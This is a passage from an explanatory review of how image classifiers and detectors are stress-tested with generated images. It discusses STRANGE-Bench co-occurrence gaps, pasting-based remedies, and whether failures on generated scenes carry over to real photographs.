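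Part of the difference between DINOv3 and the detectors may come from the scoring. DINOv3 gets credit for an object only if its confidence is at least 0.5, so a modest fall in confidence can turn a correct answer into a miss. The detectors' score depends on how they rank their answers, so the same fall need not lower it. A detector also looks for each object in a specific part of the picture, which may make it less dependent on the rest of the picture.

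Grounding DINO may also have done well because it helped choose the scenes. Stage 4 removed every scene in which the model confidently detected an object that nobody had requested. This removed some scenes with real extra objects, but it would also have removed scenes in which the detection was wrong.

Larger networks did better but still had a gap. On the generated scenes, the average gap fell from 28.1 to 19.8 points between the smallest and largest versions of DINOv3, and from 16.5 to 11.0 for OpenCLIP. More training data did not help. The gap was 10.8 for CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion. The gap also rose across three generations of DINO, though each generation changed the training method as well as the data.

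The gaps would mean little if Stable Diffusion drew objects badly in unusual combinations. To check, the researchers showed people 200 scenes and asked them to list everything they could identify. Half the scenes showed an anchor object alone in a natural setting, and half showed one with objects it rarely or never appears with in COCO. People named the anchor in 98.3% of the first group and 97.3% of the second, while the fine-tuned DINOv3 fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

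This is strong evidence that the objects were recognisable and that the classifier was at fault. The second group also contained more objects, but adding one or two usual neighbours lowered DINOv3's score by only about two points, so the number of objects cannot explain much of the drop. The figures for people come from only three raters, who saw an earlier version of the benchmark with looser checks. Stricter checks should only have made the objects easier to recognise.

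In a separate check of realism, recognisable anchors, correct boxes and unlabelled objects, 87.1% of the generated scenes passed on all four counts, compared with 95.5% of COCO photographs. But usual and unusual scenes with the same number of objects passed at about the same rate, so flaws in the images are unlikely to have caused the gap between them.

### A remedy that works better on generated scenes

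Gairola and colleagues also tried to fix the fault by changing the training images. They adapted X-Paste, an existing method that pastes cut-outs of random objects into photographs, to favour objects that rarely appear with the largest object already in the picture. Their version picks each object with a probability proportional to exp(3.5 × A), where A = (1 − NPMI)/2, or 1 for a pair that never occurs. In the example above, it would add a car to a photograph of a toaster about three times as often as a microwave, and an object that never appears with toasters about 14 times as often as a microwave. The last part of the training also uses 7,805 generated scenes of unusual combinations.

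The table shows the gap between usual and unusual neighbours before and after this training. The figures for generated scenes are averages over zero to four neighbours.

| Model | Generated scenes | COCO photographs | Objects365 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 22.2 → −0.8 | 5.5 → 3.9 | 7.9 → 7.7 |
| Co-DINO | 6.3 → 1.0 | 9.2 → 8.8 | 4.6 → 4.6 |
| Grounding DINO | 2.4 → 0.3 | 6.3 → 6.0 | 3.5 → 3.3 |

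For DINOv3, the remedy narrowed the gap by 23.0 points on generated scenes, but by only 1.6 points on COCO photographs and 0.2 points on photographs from Objects365, on which it had not trained. The gap on photographs was smaller to begin with, but the remedy closed only 29% of it on COCO, while it closed the whole gap on generated scenes.

Choosing unusual objects contributed little to these figures. Ordinary X-Paste, with its random cut-outs, had already reduced DINOv3's gap to −0.7 on generated scenes and 4.1 on COCO. Over four training runs each, the average COCO gap was 4.2 with random objects and 4.1 with unusual ones. Favouring unusual objects raised scores on the strangest scenes by one or two points, but most of the benefit seems to come from training on varied combinations of objects, whether or not they are unusual.

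The difference may have arisen because the retrained models had adapted to generated pictures. X-Paste's cut-outs include generated objects, and the last part of the training used the same generator as the benchmark. Gairola's team tested this with a second generator, and the advantage remained. But that generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, is closely related to the first and also made the generated cut-outs. Another pasting method in their comparison provides a better test because it used only cut-outs from real photographs. It reduced the gap on generated scenes from 22.2 to 4.3, so adaptation to generated pictures can explain only a small part of the improvement.

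The combinations in the photographs are also less unusual. An atypical neighbour in the COCO comparison has to occur with the anchor at least once in the training photographs, whereas between 43% and 58% of the anchor-neighbour pairs in the unusual generated scenes never occur together there. Pasting may help most with pairings that the classifier has never seen.

A third explanation is that unusual neighbours cause only part of the gap on photographs. If they caused all of it, comparing the most and least typical tenths of neighbours should give a larger gap than comparing the top and bottom fifths. For Co-DINO, the gap was 4.9 points with tenths, 9.2 with fifths, 3.9 with the top and bottom 30%, and 9.2 with halves. This variation suggests that the gap depends heavily on which photographs happen to fall into each set. The main comparison had only 389 atypical photographs, and 28 of its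 64 anchors had fewer than three each.

Objects in photographs can also be small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, whereas the captions for the generated scenes specified few objects, all in full view. If the objects in the atypical photographs are harder to see, changing which objects they appear with during training will not help. This and the small sample seem the most likely reasons so much of the gap remained. They also cast doubt on the headline range of 5 to 11 points for photographs. Co-DINO's average over the five ways of dividing the neighbours was 6.5, well below the 9.2 from dividing them into fifths.

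### Combinations that remain out of reach

A request can only test what a person or program has named. STRANGE-Bench is limited to COCO's 80 classes, which include oranges but not lemons or leaves. These classes give about 24 million possible groups of five, but the benchmark has 484 unusual scenes of that size. NPMI also ignores how objects are arranged, so it treats a toaster on a kitchen counter and a toaster hanging from the ceiling as the same combination. A tester could ask for the hanging toaster, but Metzen and colleagues note that some groups of images, such as those that share a geometric layout, are hard to describe in words. The main advantage of searching a generator's activations is still that it doesn't require a description.

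Combinations that the generator draws wrongly are also out of reach. If Stable Diffusion adds a laptop to nearly every desk, the checks reject the scenes where it was meant to be left out, and the benchmark ends up with few desks that lack a laptop. A tester who sees only the finished benchmark would not notice the shortage.

The checks can also reject scenes that the generator drew correctly. SAM3 has to find every requested object, and it may miss one in strange surroundings for the same reason that a classifier does. Its mistakes would remove some of the scenes most likely to expose the fault, and the measured gap would be too small. People could recover these scenes, but they would have to look through several thousand rejected ones.

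Leaving out the checks causes the opposite problem. PromptAttack does not verify its images, so if most images for a prompt don't show a minivan, a classifier that correctly rejects them appears to have a fault. The stranger the request, the more often a tester will have to choose between keeping such false alarms and losing the combination.

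## Whether failures on generated images carry over to photographs

A classifier can label a recognisable generated crayfish "chainlink fence" without ever making that mistake on a photograph. Generated images tend to have smoother textures than photographs, and many show one large object in a simple scene. A classifier that learned from photographs may fail because of these traits, whatever the picture shows. People would still identify the object correctly, so asking them what they see won't reveal the problem.

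### How much the generator's traces matter

A network can easily learn to detect the traces a generator leaves. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025), a network trained to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from the output of a diffusion model trained on the same photographs was right more than 98% of the time. But an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier computed similar features for many images of both kinds, which suggests that most of the traces don't affect it. In *GenSyn10* (2026), the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs recognised 96.86% of generated images of the same classes, although images of 32 by 32 pixels have little room for visible artefacts.

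Artefacts could still cause most of the failures that a search finds, because the search keeps only images that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of 10,000 images wrong because of artefacts and 0.5% wrong because of a genuine fault. The tester then has 100 failures from artefacts and 50 from the fault.

### What an unrealistic image can establish

Dunn and colleagues argue that a recognisable but unrealistic image of a palace can still show that a classifier relies on the sky, unless the search added new artefacts along with the clouds. But this doesn't show that the failure will be common in use.

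Suppose the classifier's preference for "palace" over "castle" is the sum of a score for the building and a score for the sky, which is +1 when clear and −1 when cloudy. The classifier relies on the sky equally in every image, so changing it from clear to cloudy always lowers the total by 2. In a crude generated picture, the building might score 0.5, so the total falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and the answer changes to "castle". In a sharp photograph, the building might score 3, so the total falls from 4 to 2 and the answer is still "palace".

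The number of errors in use also depends on how often the condition occurs. If 30% of palace photographs have cloudy skies and clouds cause errors on 10% of those, the fault adds three percentage points to the error rate. A generator is also a poor guide to how common a condition is. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) found blue crayfish in nine of 100 crayfish images from Google's text-to-image model Imagen, although only about one real crayfish in 10,000 is blue.

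Researchers have checked in three ways whether results on generated images carry over:

- They find photographs that match the description of a failure and run the classifier on them.
- They compare scores on generated images and photographs of the same condition.
- They retrain the classifier on generated images and measure its accuracy on photographs.

### Finding photographs that match

Wiles and colleagues turned failures into written hypotheses, which makes it possible to look for photographs. Their method works as follows:

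1. Generate many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and record how often the classifier fails.
2. Group the failures by the classifier's answer and then by visual similarity.
3. Have a captioning model, Flamingo, describe the images in each group.
4. Generate new images from each description and check whether the classifier fails more often than before.
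5. Try single sentences from the description, and drop adjectives, to find a short version that still causes the failure.

Adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt raised the share of generated flies that a ResNet-50 labelled "bee" from 0.0014% to 0.72%. Putting generated crayfish in a net raised the share labelled "chainlink fence" from 0.00047% to 1.73%. The researchers then collected 30 photographs each of flies, flies on flowers, crayfish, and crayfish in nets from Google Image Search. The classifier labelled two of the flies on flowers "bee" and four of the crayfish in nets "chainlink fence", but made neither error on the photographs of ordinary flies and crayfish.

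These numbers are encouraging but small. If nets made no difference, all four mistakes would still fall among the net photographs about 6% of the time. For the two flies, the figure is about 25%. A third hypothesis was that a green background makes Persian cats look like snow leopards. This mistake occurred on 0.0032% of generated images. At that rate, a tester would need about 31,000 photographs to expect one mistake.

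Wiles and colleagues also checked 36 more hypotheses, using the first 100 photographs that Google returned for each prompt and five separately trained ResNet-50s. The expected mistake occurred on photographs for only six of the 36 hypotheses, but for all six it was more common when the prompt included the added description. The table shows four of the six, giving the rate for the plain prompt first and then the rate with the description.

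| Object and added description | Mistaken for | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, flying | Hummingbird | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| African chameleon, orange and white, holding a stick | Agama (another lizard) | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighthouse, on a small island at the horizon | Submarine | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
| Lighter, with a flame | Candle | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |

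Some failures carry over to photographs, but at different rates. The lighter was misclassified as a "candle" far more often in generated images, while the chameleon was misclassified more often in photographs.

For the other 30 hypotheses, the expected mistake never occurred on photographs. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs, which is plausible for mistakes that affected about 1% of generated images. But that can't explain why six mistakes with rates of at least 12% on generated images never occurred on photographs. In one of the six, the classifier labelled white, fluffy feather boas "Maltese dog" in 42% of generated images. At a rate of 12%, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 100 photographs is about three in a million. Either Google's photographs didn't match the descriptions, or these failures are much rarer on photographs.

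Testing other classifiers does not show whether failures on generated images carry over to photographs. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and a second ResNet-50, trained from a different random initialisation, misclassified 78% of them. The two networks may share a fault, but artefacts in the generated images could also cause both to err.

### When the description names the wrong cause

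A photograph that matches a generated image can confirm a classifier's failure without confirming its cause. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, used Stable Diffusion to generate images of plates in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of them. The failures were mostly due to missing food rather than the grass. Plates in ImageNet usually hold food, but nearly all the generated ones were empty.

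To make plates more like ImageNet's, Vendrow and colleagues used Textual Inversion, which teaches a diffusion model a new word. The method keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the word, so that the model can best predict the noise added to ImageNet's photographs of plates. Prompts with the new word produced plates with food. The classifier recognised 90% of these plates in ordinary settings and 75% in grass, but only 6% of plates when the prompt asked for an empty one. The researchers then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, to confirm that the missing food caused the failure.

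The original images had exposed a real fault, but a tester would probably have described it incorrectly. Web photographs might have led to the same mistake, because Bing's results for a plate with utensils also showed almost only empty plates. Testing with photographs that vary food and grass separately avoids this problem, but the tester first has to suspect that food matters.

*DASH* (2025) automates the search for photographs that make vision-language models report an object that isn't there. One version first generates images that make the model report, say, a dining table when an object detector finds none. It then searches ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for similar pictures that cause the same mistake, and groups them by content. Because the final images are real, the generator's artefacts can't explain the mistakes, but the detector may overlook an object that is there.

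### Comparing scores under the same condition

Generated images can make a classifier look much more accurate than it is on photographs. The ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues tested failed on 0.11% of Imagen's images of Persian cats, compared with 16% of ImageNet's test photographs of them. The rates were 0.48% and 8% for flies, and 0.93% and 18% for crayfish. The researchers suggest that Imagen produces more typical examples than ImageNet contains.

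The failure rates also depend on the generator. The classifier labelled about 0.6% of Imagen's flies on flowers as "bee", compared with 30% (nine of 30) of those from DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Tests on generated images can underestimate or overestimate a fault. Metzen's generated minivans made one classifier's fault look too small, while for some models the gap between usual and unusual scenes was larger in STRANGE-Bench than on photographs.

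Generated images can still help a developer choose between networks. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, tested 40 segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes, a collection of European street photographs. They trained an addition to Stable Diffusion that generates a street image from a map of where each object should be. They then used Cityscapes maps to generate the same street layouts at night, in rain, snow or fog, or in India. Each map also served as the correct answer for the image generated from it. They scored the networks by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover.

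The table shows how well each network's score on the artificial images correlated with its score on real photographs of the same condition. The GAN was trained on real bad-weather photographs, while experts designed the fog simulator from physics.

| Source of test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SDXL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
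| GAN | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

For night scenes, the correlation with scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images was more than twice as high as with ordinary Cityscapes scores. The generated images therefore added information that the usual test set lacked, at least where conditions differed most from those in training.

A high correlation does not mean the scores themselves are accurate. If three networks score 60, 50 and 40 on generated night scenes and 30, 20 and 10 on real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every generated score is 30 points too high. A developer could use the generated scores to pick the best network, but not to decide whether it is safe to use at night.

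Hand-designed changes have similar limits. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) also compared segmentation networks under artificial and real conditions. Average scores correlated strongly, and artificial snow matched real snow closely, but the correlations for brightness and fog were weak. The physics-based simulator did better on fog, which suggests that the quality of the simulation matters more than whether a person or a network created it.

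Scores on generated images and photographs may not agree. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a network on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled photographs. It had low error on generated images and high error on photographs. But for networks trained normally on generated images, error on one kind of image roughly predicted error on the other.

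### ImageNet-D and the effect of selection

Classifiers can also score low on a synthetic test set simply because its makers kept only the hard images. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to combine 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, producing images such as a bench in a swimming pool. A version of CLIP recognised about 94–96% of the full set of images, compared with 75% of ImageNet's photographs. The researchers then kept only images that several chosen networks misclassified, and people removed those with unclear or wrong objects. On the remaining 4,835 images, accuracy was up to 60 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

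Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ImageNet's own photographs, and the selected photographs were even harder to recognise than the images in ImageNet-D. Another version of CLIP recognised 11% of the photographs and 22% of ImageNet-D. MiniGPT-4, a language model that accepts images, recognised 65% and 72%. The low scores on ImageNet-D are therefore not evidence that unusual backgrounds cause so many errors on photographs. Photographs of objects in the same unusual settings, such as a bench in a swimming pool, would be a better test, but the benchmark has none.

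Zhang and colleagues also tried four training methods that improve results on ImageNet-C. The most effective, DeepAugment, lowered ResNet-50's error score on that benchmark from 81.7 to 70.3, but accuracy on ImageNet-D fell slightly, from 10.2% to 9.4%. They conclude that ImageNet-C doesn't accurately represent real robustness. The result suggests that the two benchmarks expose different weaknesses, but only tests on photographs could show which matter more in use.

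### Retraining and testing on photographs

A classifier can become very good at recognising generated images without learning much about photographs. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 recognised 79.6% of new images from the same generator but 45.5% of ImageNet's photographs. When the training images came from FLUX, a newer generator, the figures were 95.5% and 19.3%. Training on ImageNet itself raised accuracy on the photographs to 73.0%. The benefit of retraining on generated images should therefore be measured on photographs. Retraining with DETECT's generated faces, for example, removed the failures on new generated tests but left ordinary accuracy unchanged.

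Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, did measure the benefit on photographs. Their tool, DESIGNATE (presented at the software engineering conference FSE in 2025), combines a driving simulator with a GAN. A genetic algorithm chooses a car's position and direction. The simulator produces a map of what the car would see, and the GAN turns it into a realistic street scene. The algorithm favours scenes that a segmentation network gets wrong and that differ from those already found.

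For each method, the researchers added up to 900 images to the original training photographs, retrained the network, and repeated the process ten times. They did the same with a network that identifies rocks and sand in images from Mars. The table gives the median IoU on real test photographs for cars in the street scenes and for all types of terrain on Mars.

| Retraining | Streets | Mars |
|---|---|---|
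| None | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| More training on the original photographs | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Random GAN images | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Search with the simulator alone | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Search with the GAN, for failures only | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Search with the GAN, for varied failures (DESIGNATE) | 0.90 | 0.53 |

This is good evidence that generated failures can improve performance on photographs. The comparison with random GAN images separates the benefit of the search from that of extra data. On both tasks, searching for failures alone scored only 0.01 higher than using random images, so most of DESIGNATE's advantage seems to come from variety. The Mars network also got worse on the photographs it had handled best, with its 75th-percentile score falling from 0.77 to 0.69.

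However, the test photographs showed ordinary scenes, and the researchers did not look for photographs of the situations the search had found. The retrained network may be better at finding cars in general, so its higher score doesn't confirm that any individual failure would have occurred on a real street.

Training on generated images can improve accuracy on photographs even when those images cause no failures. Zhang and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on generated images that their chosen networks had classified correctly. Its accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings, rose from 21.5% to 26.1%, compared with 24.8% after more training on ImageNet. Its accuracy rose much more on the generated images of ImageNet-D, from 8.6% to 27.9%. The remedy tested on STRANGE-Bench likewise helped far more on generated scenes than on photographs.

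### Generating objects outside their usual context

A developer who already knows about a bias can generate images to counter it. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) does this for objects that usually appear together, such as skis and people. Its method, DecoupleGen, teaches Stable Diffusion a new word for the background of a training photograph. With that word in the prompt, a developer can generate skis in the same setting without a person. The diffusion model redraws the whole scene, so the skis aren't left floating where the person was. For scenes with several objects, a segmentation network checks that the skis are present and the person is gone.

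On NICO, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, Liang and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst combination of object and context. It was 35.0% without generated images, 33.5% with 229,000 images from ordinary prompts, and 49.2% with the same number from DecoupleGen. Feedback Guidance, an earlier method that also uses ordinary prompts but steers the diffusion model with feedback from a classifier, reached 49.2% too. The choice of images therefore mattered much more than their number, and choosing them by the classifier's own uncertainty helped substantially on photographs.

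The gains on COCO were smaller. Liang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a network ranks photographs containing an object above those without it. Adding 96,000 DecoupleGen images raised average precision from 24.1 to 29.5 for objects without their usual companions. Giving unusual photographs more weight in training raised it to 28.2 with no generated images, but lowered the score for objects with their usual companions from 64.8 to 59.9. DecoupleGen raised that score to 66.4, which left a gap of about 37 points between objects with and without their usual companions. The generated images also introduced new pairings, such as wine glasses with dining tables, which a retrained classifier might learn to rely on.
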